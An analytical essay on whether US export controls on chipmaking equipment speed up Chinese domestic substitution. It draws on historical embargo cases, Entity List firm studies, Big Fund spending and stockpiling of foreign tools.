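Copying kept Soviet engineers behind because the West had newer technology by the time they reproduced a factory. Soviet managers also had little reason to adopt new technology, since any disruption could make them miss their production quotas. The CIA found that Soviet computer makers gave customers poor installation support and slow maintenance, and got too little feedback from them. This history counts against the argument that controls backfire, because Soviet manufacturers had the captive customers that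 controls are supposed to give Chinese firms, but those customers could not make them improve their products.

CoCom covered the whole Soviet bloc, so historians have to judge its effect without an unaffected region for comparison, like the one between northern and southern France. Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military technology. *Hard Then, Harder Now* treats his work as authoritative but puts more weight on the failings of the Soviet economy. Cappiello (2010), a thesis on the 1960s, argues that the two causes interacted. Western controls changed Soviet technology policy, and policies on both sides then widened the technology gap. If that is right, the Soviet response to the embargo helped put the country further behind.

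China differs from the Soviet Union in ways that should help it. Chinese firms compete with one another, sell abroad and have absorbed foreign technology very well in industries such as solar panels. Controls on the Soviet bloc were also easier to enforce because the bloc traded little with the West, as the Jamestown Foundation (2023) points out. *Hard Then, Harder Now* suggests that today's controls may even be improving China's technological capability. Its evidence is mostly a list of Chinese achievements since 2023, including Huawei's phone chips and DeepSeek's AI models. These show that Chinese firms can work around shortages, but not that they are further ahead than they would have been with free access to foreign chips.

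### Satellites and the rivals that American rules may have created

According to New Space Economy, Congress moved commercial satellites in 1998 from the Commerce Department's export rules to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), State Department rules written for weapons, after security lapses by American satellite companies. The change took effect in 1999, and critics say it mainly helped foreign manufacturers. *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, argues that the United States gave up a chance to lead the market without affecting its opponents' capabilities. It notes that foreign firms advertised satellites as "ITAR-free."

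The label is good evidence that some buyers wanted to avoid American rules, but weaker evidence that the rules created those competitors, because European and other manufacturers might have grown anyway. The Departments of Defense and State's *Final Report to Congress* (2012) concluded that two types of satellite were not purely defence-related and did not belong on the munitions list. That supports the complaint that the rules were too broad, but it does not measure how many sales were lost because of them.

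Hwang and Weinstein take a more favourable view of satellite controls in *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, a historical study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They find that the controls slowed rivals without stopping them. The controls had some effect because production was concentrated in a few places, but that effect faded as advanced technology became an ordinary commodity. The critics could still be partly right, since the same rules could have both delayed China and sent business to Europe.

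China's space industry has become strong. Scherer (2026), writing for ITIF, says that it leads in navigation and Earth observation satellites but still lacks fully operational reusable rockets and large, modern constellations for satellite internet. Pollpeter (2023) credits Russian technology and know-how, long-term planning, ample funding and a younger, better-educated workforce. Beijing might have supplied most of that without any American restrictions, so the case shows that China can build a strategic industry despite controls but doesn't show that controls caused it to. China's chipmakers also have no comparable partner, since Russia does not make advanced lithography machines.

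### Japan's restrictions on three chemicals

In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chip and display makers needed. Exporters now had to get a licence for each contract instead of a bulk licence. Chipmakers print circuit patterns with photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, and etch and clean wafers with hydrogen fluoride. The third chemical, fluorinated polyimide, goes into flexible displays. Japan made about 90% of the world's photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, and 70% of its hydrogen fluoride, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

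Makioka and Zhang's *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (2023) compared trade in these chemicals with trade that the controls did not affect. It found that the controls cut Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea by 87.9% but did not cause a large decline in exports of the other two chemicals. Korea International Trade Association data on import shares, cited in Asia Business Daily's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*, show a similar contrast.

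| Chemical | Japan's share of Korean imports, 2019 | Share in 2022 | Korean production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32.2% | 7.7% | Mass production of high-purity grades from 2020 |
| Photoresist | 88.3% | 77.4% | First mass production in late 2022 |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 42.9% | 33.3% | Two firms with their own technology and plants |

The 2019 figures include six months under the controls, but Makioka and Zhang give almost the same shares for hydrogen fluoride and photoresist in 2018. Their 2018 figure for polyimide is only 21%, apparently because they use a broader trade category.

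South Korea quickly replaced most of the hydrogen fluoride it bought from Japan. Imports from Japan fell from about $67 million in 2018 to $9.4 million in 2020 and $8.3 million in 2022, according to figures from Asia Business Daily and ETNews. Samsung funded one Korean producer, Soulbrain, which began mass production in early 2020. South Korea also bought more from other countries, so the drop in Japanese imports overstates how much Korean firms replaced. One Korean trade professor told Asia Business Daily that companies had been paying 110 or 120 won for what should have cost 100.

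Japan restricted hydrogen fluoride more severely than photoresist. Officials delayed licences for liquid hydrogen fluoride until November 2019 while approving exports of the other two chemicals, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports*. A month later, Japan let its companies apply for three-year bulk licences for photoresist, as Shilov (2019) reported in *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*. Korean firms therefore had less need to replace Japanese photoresist. Photoresist was also harder to make, so we cannot tell from the import shares how much each factor mattered.

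Rino Choi, a professor at Inha University, told The Elec that the restrictions had done Korean chipmakers very little harm and that imports of all three chemicals had continued. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023. By then, they had given Korean firms a reason to find other suppliers without cutting supplies enough to slow chip production, so the case shows the effect of that incentive almost in isolation.

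### When an embargo builds up a rival industry

The table compares the cases on the four features most likely to explain their different outcomes. The ratings are rough, and several features changed during the longer cases.

| Case | Technical complexity | Home market | Other foreign sources | Product frontier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French cotton spinning | Low | Large, with competing firms | Smuggled British yarn; raw cotton from several countries | Moving fast | Net exporter within about 15 years |
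| Soviet computing | High | Large, but with no competition | Few legal sources; extensive theft | Moving fast | Still far behind after four decades |
| Chinese satellites | High | Large and state-led | Russia | Moving, with older technology spreading | Leads in some areas and trails in others |
| Korean hydrogen fluoride | Moderate | Small, with rich buyers | Several | Fairly stable | Largely replaced Japanese supply within two years |
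| Korean photoresist | High | Small, with rich buyers | Few, mostly tied to Japan | Moving with each chip generation | Still mostly Japanese after three years |

Technical complexity matters most when the restriction also covers the equipment needed to make the product. French spinners could build a jenny in a workshop, but making an AI chip takes many different machines. In this respect, China's position in advanced chips is closer to the Soviet Union's than to France's.

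A large home market helps a country replace embargoed imports, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. South Korea replaced most of its Japanese hydrogen fluoride even though the business was worth only tens of millions of dollars a year, because Samsung and SK Hynix stood to lose far more than that. The Soviet Union had a huge captive market and gained little from it. Success seems to depend on whether customers can reward a better supplier. Chinese customers can, although official pressure to buy domestic products makes it harder.

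Other foreign suppliers reduce the harm from an embargo but also weaken the case for building a domestic industry. China could still buy many chipmaking machines from abroad after 2022, much as South Korea could buy chemicals from Taiwan and Belgium. But China has no foreign alternative to ASML for EUV lithography. Hwang and Weinstein find that controls work better on concentrated supply chains, which suggests that the EUV controls should last longer than most.

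A **moving frontier** means that a copy may be out of date by the time it is ready. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, find that the 16-bit computing performance of Nvidia's best data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, if a rival took three years to match today's best chip, the best chip by then would be more than four times as fast. British spinning also improved quickly, and the real price of fine yarn fell tenfold in about ten years. French firms could keep up because each improvement was a new design for a cheap machine, which they could copy without a large network of foreign suppliers.

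The closest precedent therefore depends on the part of the chip industry. Chinese makers of etching and cleaning tools for older nodes resemble the French spinners in that workable designs exist, foreign competition has shrunk, and several domestic firms want the orders. In EUV lithography and the newest HBM, China faces technical obstacles more like those of Soviet computing, but it has better companies and far more money. No case in the table involves both technology this complex and a target this capable, so none is a reliable basis for forecasting what will happen with advanced AI chips.

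### Why eventual diffusion says little about the delay

Skeptics of export controls often say that technology eventually spreads, and history largely supports them. French firms learned mechanised spinning despite Britain's ban on exporting the machines, and the Soviet Union obtained integrated circuits despite CoCom. Hwang and Weinstein conclude that a motivated rival will acquire an important technology and that controls can only help determine when. CNAS (2020) warned that the first Trump administration's use of export controls would probably have "tactical and ephemeral" results.

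But this claim is about whether the target acquires a technology, and the length of the window depends on when it does. South Korea took less than two years to replace most of its Japanese hydrogen fluoride, while the Soviet Union was still behind in computing when it collapsed. Both cases fit the claim. The claim also concerns a particular technology, such as the integrated circuit, rather than the frontier. A country can acquire every generation of a technology and still be years behind each time.

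The speed of diffusion in one industry does not carry over to another. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that leads in AI are short-lived, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A chip factory is much harder to copy than those systems, which are software that developers can copy or imitate without building anything physical.

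Even an accurate measure of the lag would not show how much of it the controls caused. If Soviet computing was five to ten years behind, quotas and bad management accounted for some of those years and would have done so even without CoCom. Mountain estimated that controls had contributed to a lead of two to five years, so the part due to controls alone was presumably smaller.

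## China's chip drive before and after October 2022

China, like the Soviet Union, had domestic reasons for lagging and for trying to catch up. Its government was working to replace foreign chips long before Washington restricted them, so the controls can account only for what Beijing and Chinese companies did beyond their existing plans. The answer also depends on the comparison date. If the comparison starts with the October 2022 rule, China's reaction to the ZTE ban of April 2018 falls in the "before" period, even though an American control caused that reaction too.

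### Plans and funds since 2006

China's 2006 science and technology plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors and began state "mega projects" to reach it, according to Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS equipment study. The government put much more money behind the goal in 2014, when it set up the Big Fund. In 2015 it launched Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan for leadership in advanced manufacturing, and that September a technical roadmap set targets for chipmaking equipment.

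| Equipment | Target | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for 90 to 32 nanometres | 50% Chinese-made | Before 2020 |
| Lithography machines for 90 nanometres | 50% Chinese-made | Before 2020 |
| Machines for 20 to 14 nanometres | 30% Chinese-made | Before 2025 |
| Immersion DUV lithography, which prints through a film of water to get finer patterns | Production in China | Before 2025 |
| EUV lithography | Production in China | Before 2030 |

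The roadmap came out almost four years before the Dutch government cancelled SMIC's licence for EUV equipment. China therefore already wanted its own EUV machines before the current controls stopped it from buying foreign ones.

Bernstein Research, an equity research firm that Allen cites, predicted in September 2024 that China would probably beat its targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials. In their localisation essay for CSIS, Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell count Chinese toolmakers' 35% share of their home market in 2025 as beating a 30% target. But the roadmap set that target for machines for 20 to 14 nanometres, and the recent gains were probably in older nodes.

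The Big Fund began in September 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and a second phase followed in October 2019 with about 204 billion. The third phase, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two combined. It brought in six large state-owned banks, which put up about a third of the capital.

The fund was already growing before the October 2022 rule. Its second phase was 47% larger than its first. If the third phase, which came after the rule, had grown in the same proportion, it would have had about 300 billion yuan, so only some 44 billion (about $6 billion) is above the earlier trend. Two phases are weak evidence of a trend, and the second may also have been partly a reaction to US restrictions, since it began five months after Washington put Huawei on the Entity List. Even so, most of the third phase's money cannot safely be attributed to the 2022 controls.

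### Research spending at eight toolmakers

Allen collected the research spending of the eight largest listed Chinese equipment makers to see whether the controls set off a boom. These companies spent little on research before 2015. Their spending then grew extremely fast and was still growing fast after October 2022, although the growth rate has fallen somewhat since 2021. If the 2022 controls had started the boom, growth should have sped up after them.

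Allen offers two explanations for the slowdown. One is that the controls of 2018 to 2020 made Chinese officials and chipmakers more eager for domestic tools, while Chinese toolmakers could still buy American parts and advice. By 2022 that eagerness and the industry's ability to use more money well were close to their limit, so the new rules added little incentive and removed much of the foreign help. The other is that chipmakers rushed to buy foreign machines ahead of expected bans, which temporarily reduced demand for Chinese ones.

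These explanations have different implications for the window. Demand for Chinese machines should recover once chipmakers have installed the machines they stockpiled, but the loss of foreign parts and advice keeps slowing toolmakers until they find replacements. Growth may also have slowed simply because companies that start from almost nothing rarely keep up their early growth rates. Allen says his data cannot establish which explanation is right.

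The data also include revenue from batteries and solar equipment, which make up about 18% of sales at Naura, one of the eight. They omit Shanghai Microelectronics Equipment, China's main maker of lithography machines, and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries. If the controls pushed Huawei into building its own tools, these figures would miss much of the response.

Allen's first explanation supports the backfire argument more than his headline finding does. If fear of American controls helped to drive spending from 2018 to 2020, then earlier controls caused part of the fast growth that preceded those of October 2022. Allen concludes that half measures by Washington provoke nearly as much Chinese investment as strict controls do, but deny China much less. However, spending had been growing fast since 2015, and American controls cannot explain the first three years of that growth.

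Allen also points to solar cells and electric cars, in which China advanced without American export controls. The United States never restricted the machines that make silicon solar cells, and China now dominates production of both the cells and the machines. Naura sells equipment to both solar and chip factories. Allen attributes the different outcomes mainly to the much greater complexity of chipmaking machines. Tesla worked closely with local suppliers after it moved into Chinese manufacturing in late 2018. More than 95% of the parts for its Shanghai factory now come from China, and the suppliers it helped improve also serve its competitors.

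China evidently does not need an embargo to build an industry. Foreign companies can speed up substitution by teaching their future rivals, and they were doing so in chips too. Until October 2022, American equipment makers helped Chinese customers plan factories and fix production problems, and industry sources told CSIS that these companies sometimes did contract research on advanced processes. But Allen chose two successes, and neither case shows whether an embargo would have brought success earlier or later.

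### The customers that subsidies did not win

Shivakumar and colleagues think the export controls brought Chinese suppliers customers that state funding had not. They cite an estimate that this funding has totaled $150 billion since China's push of 2014 and 2015.

Their point about customers is a good answer to Allen's argument that sales do not weaken Beijing's commitment to self-reliance. Allen imagines the United States offering to sell China nuclear submarines, which China would buy and copy while still paying for its own submarine industry. But a navy buys what its government tells it to. Chip companies had resisted official pressure for decades, and their choices determine whether a domestic toolmaker gets the orders it needs to improve.

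The evidence that customers have become more willing to buy Chinese chips is less clear than the argument. In 2024, China's industry ministry reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Operators that obey the order are not switching by choice, and the ministry might have issued it without the export controls. Shivakumar and colleagues themselves say that buyers of older chips are switching to Chinese products because of fear of new controls, government pressure and better products, but they have no way to separate the effects of the three.

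Order records from Chinese factories would help settle the dispute. For each type of machine, researchers would need to know when a chipmaker first tested a Chinese model, whether it ordered more, and for which node. If the controls created willing customers, repeat orders should have risen soon after each new rule, including at private factories that had received no instructions from officials. The increase should have been largest for the types of machine the rule covered. If Allen is right, orders should depend mainly on how hard the machine is to make and should not change sharply around the dates of the rules.

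Bernstein's review finds that a technology's complexity predicts China's progress in it better than whether it is controlled. But the United States chose to control some of the hardest technologies, where progress would have been slow anyway. A fair test would compare controlled and uncontrolled machines of similar difficulty.

The two CSIS papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Allen accepts that the controls increased Chinese demand for domestic tools. They differ on whether the industry had been held back by a lack of demand. It probably had been for etching and cleaning machines at older nodes, where Chinese models were nearly good enough. In advanced lithography, China still lacks a machine that a factory could use in production, and more demand can do little to change that quickly. Recent gains have been concentrated in older nodes, which is consistent with this difference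 between tools.

### YMTC and Huawei prepare for a cut-off

The memory maker YMTC reacted to the threat of controls before any major ones applied to it. After the ZTE ban, China's central government told local governments to "do everything in their power" for the chip industry. In 2019, YMTC began a campaign to remove American inputs from its supply chain, according to Nikkei Asia reporting that Allen cites. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on it full time, and the company formed several major partnerships with Chinese equipment makers.

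YMTC began its campaign to reduce its dependence on American technology three years before the October 2022 rule, so the rule cannot have caused it. Earlier American policy probably did, since YMTC had seen what happened to ZTE. Such early preparation makes a control less useful to hold in reserve, and YMTC could prepare while it still had full access to American machines. But three years of work by a large team didn't end its dependence on American technology or protect it from the shortages and layoffs that followed the rule.

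Huawei lost more than YMTC did. Its design arm, HiSilicon, relied on TSMC to make its Kirin phone processors. After the 2019 listing, Washington tightened the rules in 2020 so that TSMC needed a licence to make them. The last Kirin from TSMC, in 2020, used a 5-nanometre process. In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, with a 7-nanometre processor made in China by SMIC. That chip was one generation older than the one Huawei had lost three years earlier, while Apple's new iPhone that autumn used a 3-nanometre chip from TSMC.

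Without the controls, SMIC would have struggled to win Huawei as a customer, since Huawei had little reason to move its best phone chip from TSMC. This matches the incentive effect that supporters of the argument describe. But SMIC had made simple 7-nanometre chips for cryptocurrency mining before October 2022, so the rule issued that month did not prompt it to develop the process. The Mate 60 Pro is better evidence of a response to the earlier controls on Huawei and SMIC than to the October 2022 rule.

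Huawei's research spending rose fastest around the time the United States added it to the Entity List in 2019. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) reports that spending grew by 19% a year from 2015 to 2018, from 59.6 billion yuan to 101.5 billion. It rose by 30% in 2019, then by only 7% a year, reaching 161.5 billion yuan in 2022. Because sales fell, research took an unusually large share of revenue from 2021. If the controls stimulated Huawei's research, most of the effect came immediately, before losing TSMC as a supplier reduced its sales.

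### What happened to firms on the Entity List

Several studies compare how firms on the Entity List and unlisted firms changed over time, and their results differ even in direction. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, found that listed firms patented less, while *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* reports more patenting and more research. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* also finds more research, measured as spending relative to a firm's size. Hayakawa and Yang found no change in research spending. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used company accounts and found that listed firms shrank.

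| Study | Listed firms and period | Comparison group | Effect of listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Firms listed in 2013–2019, from a sample of about 28,000 that patent | Unlisted firms in the same sector with similar patent records | Patents down 9.9%, or 14.0% when adjusted for quality |
| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | Stock-market companies, 2017–2022 | Other stock-market companies | Patent applications and research input up |
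| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Stock-market manufacturers | Other stock-market manufacturers | Research intensity up 16.58% in the next year |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Stock-market manufacturers and IT firms, 2015–2022 | Firms with similar productivity, capital, ownership and subsidies | No significant change in research; assets down about 6%; subsidies up about 23% |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 public and private firms, 2012–2024 | Unlisted firms in the same industries | Revenue down 58%, employment 33% and assets 36% |

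Part of the disagreement comes from the use of ratios. If a firm shrinks while its research budget stays the same, its research intensity rises. The 6% fall in assets that Hayakawa and Yang found would alone raise research as a share of assets by about 6.4%. That could account for some of the 16.58% increase that *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports, though probably not all of it.

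Washington was also more likely to list firms that were more productive and more heavily subsidised, Hayakawa and Yang found. Such firms might have increased their research faster than others anyway, so comparing them with ordinary firms can overstate how much the controls spurred research. Hayakawa and Yang reduced this problem by matching listed firms to similar unlisted ones, but they followed firms for no more than a year after the year of listing, which is a short time for research. Yu, Wang and Zhang, in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, used data on publicly traded companies from 2010 to 2017 and found that controls reduced innovation at first but led firms to do more of their own research in the long run.

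Cao and colleagues found that the initial drop in patenting came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms with no such partners patented more after listing, at least when the count includes firms that had not been patenting every year. Listing therefore seems to have hurt firms by cutting them off from people who knew things they did not. It did less damage to the overall patenting of companies that already had large stocks of patents.

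Albertson and colleagues report very large losses, but their sample warrants some caution. Of 1,227 Chinese names on the Entity List, only 149 had enough data, and each of those had at least three years of accounts after listing. Firms that closed or stopped reporting are therefore missing, which helps explain why listing appeared to have no effect on solvency. The fall in revenue grew from 35% in the first year to 82% in the fifth, but the fifth-year figure comes only from firms listed before 2020.

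Hayakawa and Yang, by contrast, found no significant fall in total income. They counted every publicly traded company in a listed group as listed, including some that the controls may have barely affected. The effect on productivity is also unsettled. Hayakawa and Yang found that income per employee gradually rose after listing, whereas in Albertson and colleagues' data, sales fell faster than employment, so revenue per employee fell.

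None of these estimates directly measures the incentive effect, which matters most to the backfire argument. A listed firm bears the denial effect, while the incentive effect goes mostly to the Chinese companies that replace its foreign suppliers. Cao and colleagues looked for an incentive effect by using patent citations to trace which fields draw on which others. Patenting rose modestly in fields that supply technology to the sanctioned fields and fell in fields that use technology from them.

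In their study of the 2007 American rule, Liu and colleagues found a much larger effect on suppliers. They compared 1,321 Chinese suppliers of restricted goods with 677 suppliers of goods that officials had dropped from the draft rule. Patent applications related to the restricted goods rose by 361% in the first group relative to the second. But the starting point was tiny, and the increase amounts to about one extra application a year for every 14 firms. They also identified the suppliers from 2014 tax records, seven years after the rule, so some firms may have become suppliers because they had innovated, which would exaggerate the effect.

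When Liu and colleagues matched each firm to a close counterpart, the rise in importers' research spending also became statistically insignificant, but the rise in patents remained significant. The importers had not prospered from their extra effort by 2013, since their sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% relative to the comparison group.

The October 2022 rule will be harder to study this way. Because it applies to China as a whole, unlisted chipmakers are no longer an unaffected comparison group.

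### Patents and the science behind them

A rise in patents may have little to do with substitution. A company can patent an improvement to an etching machine years before the machine works reliably in a factory, if it ever does. Chipmakers also keep much of their most valuable knowledge, such as the exact settings of a production process, as trade secrets. Liu and colleagues found that patents later granted by China's patent office also increased, which makes it less likely that firms were just copying foreign inventions, though a granted patent may still not lead to a product that anyone buys.

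Companies can also file fewer patents without losing the ability to invent, since a company that expects to sell less in a country has less need to protect its inventions there. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that Chinese companies filed fewer patents abroad in fields affected by American restrictions, and suggests that the shrinking American market gave them less reason to innovate and file. It also finds that American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% compared with unaffected fields.

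*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) examines where Chinese inventors get their science by tracing scientific phrases in 6.7 million Chinese patents to earlier research papers. In 2000, Chinese papers accounted for 1% of these links and American papers for 32%. The Chinese share overtook the American share in 2021, and by 2025 China had 26% and the United States 17%. China's share was also larger in semiconductors by 2025.

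These figures describe a long trend and do not test the effect of controls. The Chinese share rises partly because China now publishes so many papers, including papers on ideas that first appeared elsewhere. Among ideas more than ten years old, 41% originated in the United States and 3% in China. For newer ideas, China overtook the United States as the leading source in 2017, the year before the ZTE ban.

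Chen and Esposito conclude that restricting China's access to American science is becoming less effective. That may be true of published science, but it has limited relevance to the chip controls, which restrict machines, parts and practical help. A Chinese engineer can read a paper on EUV light sources and still be unable to buy or build a light source that runs reliably all day.

### What the state money bought

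Hayakawa and Yang found that subsidies rose 23% after firms were listed, but research spending did not rise significantly. The extra subsidies went to firms facing the strictest licensing policy, while those with a chance of getting licences built up their inventories. Government money may therefore have sustained research that the controls would otherwise have cut. That would weaken the denial effect, but it would not make Chinese substitutes arrive sooner than they would have without controls.

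Some of the money produced nothing. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, founded in 2017, planned to invest about 128 billion yuan in factories for chips at 14 nanometres and below. It hired a former head of research at TSMC and bought a lithography machine from ASML, which it pledged to a bank as security for a loan before using it. The project ran out of money in 2020. The local government took it over and dismissed the staff in 2021, before the company had made any commercial chips.

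Hongxin began before the ZTE ban, so it is also evidence that local officials would spend heavily on chips without an American threat. Even if all its money had arrived, it would still have needed engineers who could run an advanced process, and China had few of them. Later subsidized projects had to compete for the same people. The loss of American engineers after October 2022 made them even scarcer, so each extra yuan probably bought less progress in advanced chips.

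The money was easier to spend on older technology. According to Shivakumar and colleagues, China's capacity for mature chips grew four times as fast as world demand from 2014 to 2025 and reached about half of global capacity. Chinese carmakers and appliance makers can now buy far more of their chips at home, which raises China's localisation rate but adds almost nothing to its AI compute.

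## Stockpiling and domestic replacement of chipmaking equipment

Chinese state money achieved more in mature chips than in advanced ones partly because China could get the machines that mature chips require. A country that imports its chipmaking equipment needs foreign permission to expand a factory. If its own companies made every machine on the production line, it could build as many lines as it could afford, and foreign governments could no longer limit how many chips it made. How long the window lasts therefore depends largely on equipment, since a ban on finished accelerators hurts China only while its factories cannot make enough of them.

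The type of machine that Chinese companies make worst limits which chips China can produce with domestic equipment alone. Chinese factories can get around this limit for some years by using foreign machines they bought before a ban. In 2026 they still rely far more on these stockpiled machines than on Chinese lithography machines.

### How far Chinese toolmakers have got

Lithography is the weakest type of Chinese chipmaking equipment. A typical DUV machine prints with 193-nanometre light, while an EUV machine uses 13.5-nanometre light and can print finer patterns in fewer steps (Kwang and Lee, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). An immersion DUV machine, which prints through water, produces 28-nanometre-class features in one exposure and can reach 7 nanometres with repeated exposures, according to the ChinaTechNews.com article *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026).

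China began producing its own immersion lithography machines in July 2026, a source told Reuters. The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* names the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023. Aishengna took over teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), long China's main lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up affiliated with a Huawei-backed toolmaker. It reportedly plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong. The source said the machines need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares the five machines a year with ASML's 130.

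The 2015 roadmap called for Chinese immersion machines before 2025, so Aishengna started about a year and a half late. It still started much sooner than some outsiders expected. A month before, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had put commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. That forecast could still prove right, because five machines that need more testing do not amount to commercial-scale production. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, is also wary of announcements. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), he says that China claimed a machine using 193-nanometre light a few years ago, but that he has yet to hear of a factory using it in mass production. Sales of wafers that SMIC printed on Aishengna's machines would be much better evidence than delivery dates.

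Chinese companies have done much better in etching, which removes material from the wafer, and deposition, which adds thin films to it. They supply 40% of the Chinese market for both, according to CSIS's localisation essay. Naura, China's largest equipment group, reportedly supplies 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines.

Naura's etching tools have moved beyond older nodes. Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025) reported that SMIC was testing them on a 7-nanometre line, soon after Naura had deployed such tools at 14 nanometres. Naura and a smaller rival, Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), are replacing some tools from Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The tests matter for AI chips because SMIC makes accelerators at about 7 nanometres, using repeated exposures that require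 extra etching. SMIC is still only testing the tools, and may decide they are too unreliable to order in quantity.

Chinese makers are also strong in cleaning equipment. Analysts told Reuters that China was roughly 50% self-sufficient in machines that clean wafers and remove photoresist, a market Japanese companies used to dominate.

Inspection machines, a specialism of the American company KLA, measure each layer and find defects before the factory does more work on a bad wafer. In Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026), analysts at the research firm TrendForce say Chinese tools have made the most progress in Chinese factories in etching, deposition and cleaning, but they do not list inspection. A weakness in inspection would do the most harm on SMIC's advanced lines, where every additional exposure is another chance to misalign a pattern.

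### The stock of foreign machines

Chinese chipmakers responded to the controls by buying foreign machines while they still could. This buying surged and later declined, as ASML's sales show. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* gives the figures for 2022 and 2024, which cover machines only. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, gives the figures for 2025 and all of 2026. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) gives the figure for early 2026.

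| Period | China's share of ASML's sales | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 15% | Machines |
| 2024 | 40% | Machines |
| 2025 | 29.1% | All net sales |
| First half of 2026 | About 16% | All net sales |
| Whole of 2026, forecast | About 20% | All net sales |

Other toolmakers had the same experience. CSIS's equipment study found that the combined China revenue of Applied Materials, Lam and KLA, the three largest American toolmakers, grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is an estimate. Tokyo Electron also did better in China than in the rest of the world. In 2026 Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron still got a larger share of their revenue from China than ASML did, according to Hindustan Times.

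The sellers concluded that Chinese customers were putting some of these machines into storage. In July 2024, the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to "digest" the machines and spare parts they already had. The next month, a Lam executive described several years of "inventory stocking." In the CSIS study, Allen infers that many machines had not yet been installed.

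China's share of ASML's sales has since fallen by half from its peak, but this does not prove that Chinese factories are using stockpiled machines instead of buying new ones. The share also falls when customers elsewhere buy more, as they have during the AI boom. If ASML's total sales grew by about 45% in 2026, for example, China's share could drop from 29.1% to 20% while its purchases stayed at their 2025 level. Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, expects Chinese demand to stay strong in 2027 and beyond as new factories open. Some of what looked like stockpiling was probably ordinary expansion.

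Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. They therefore added over 170 in about three years, even though the Dutch government restricted the best DUV models in 2023. At the rate it plans for 2027, Aishengna would take 17 years to make 340 machines, and each would probably do less work than one of ASML's.

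Stockpiled equipment lets Chinese chipmakers expand production but not move to much finer nodes. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, so China has none stockpiled. David Dai, an analyst at Bernstein, told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have.

### How stockpiling delays both effects

Stockpiling weakens a control by delaying its effect on chipmakers, but it also delays orders for Chinese toolmakers. Suppose a chipmaker installs 100 etching machines a year, 80 of them foreign. It expects a ban in two years, so it buys 160 extra foreign machines before then. It can then keep installing 100 machines a year for two years after the ban. Chinese toolmakers hoping to supply the other 80 machines a year have to wait until the stock runs out.

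The delay could still help China, because toolmakers that see the ban coming can raise money and develop products while stockpiled equipment keeps factories running. Joanna Chiao of TrendForce describes Chinese strategy over the past five years as combining large purchases abroad with heavy spending on research at home. However, a chipmaker with plenty of new Lam machines has less reason to put up with an unreliable Chinese one, so Chinese toolmakers get fewer chances to learn from how their machines perform in use. Stockpiling therefore helps them most in the early stages of development and may hold them back later.

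Stockpiling can produce both record foreign equipment sales and rising Chinese chip output in the first few years of a control, which makes the control's early results hard to interpret. Defenders of controls may take the sales as evidence that Chinese substitution is weak, while critics may take the output as evidence that the control has failed.

### Spare parts and servicing

A stockpiled machine is useful only if someone can install and maintain it. Zhang notes that chipmakers rely on ASML's technicians to limit interruptions and improve machines already in use. American engineers need a licence to help China's advanced factories, so even a machine bought before the controls took effect could be difficult to start up.

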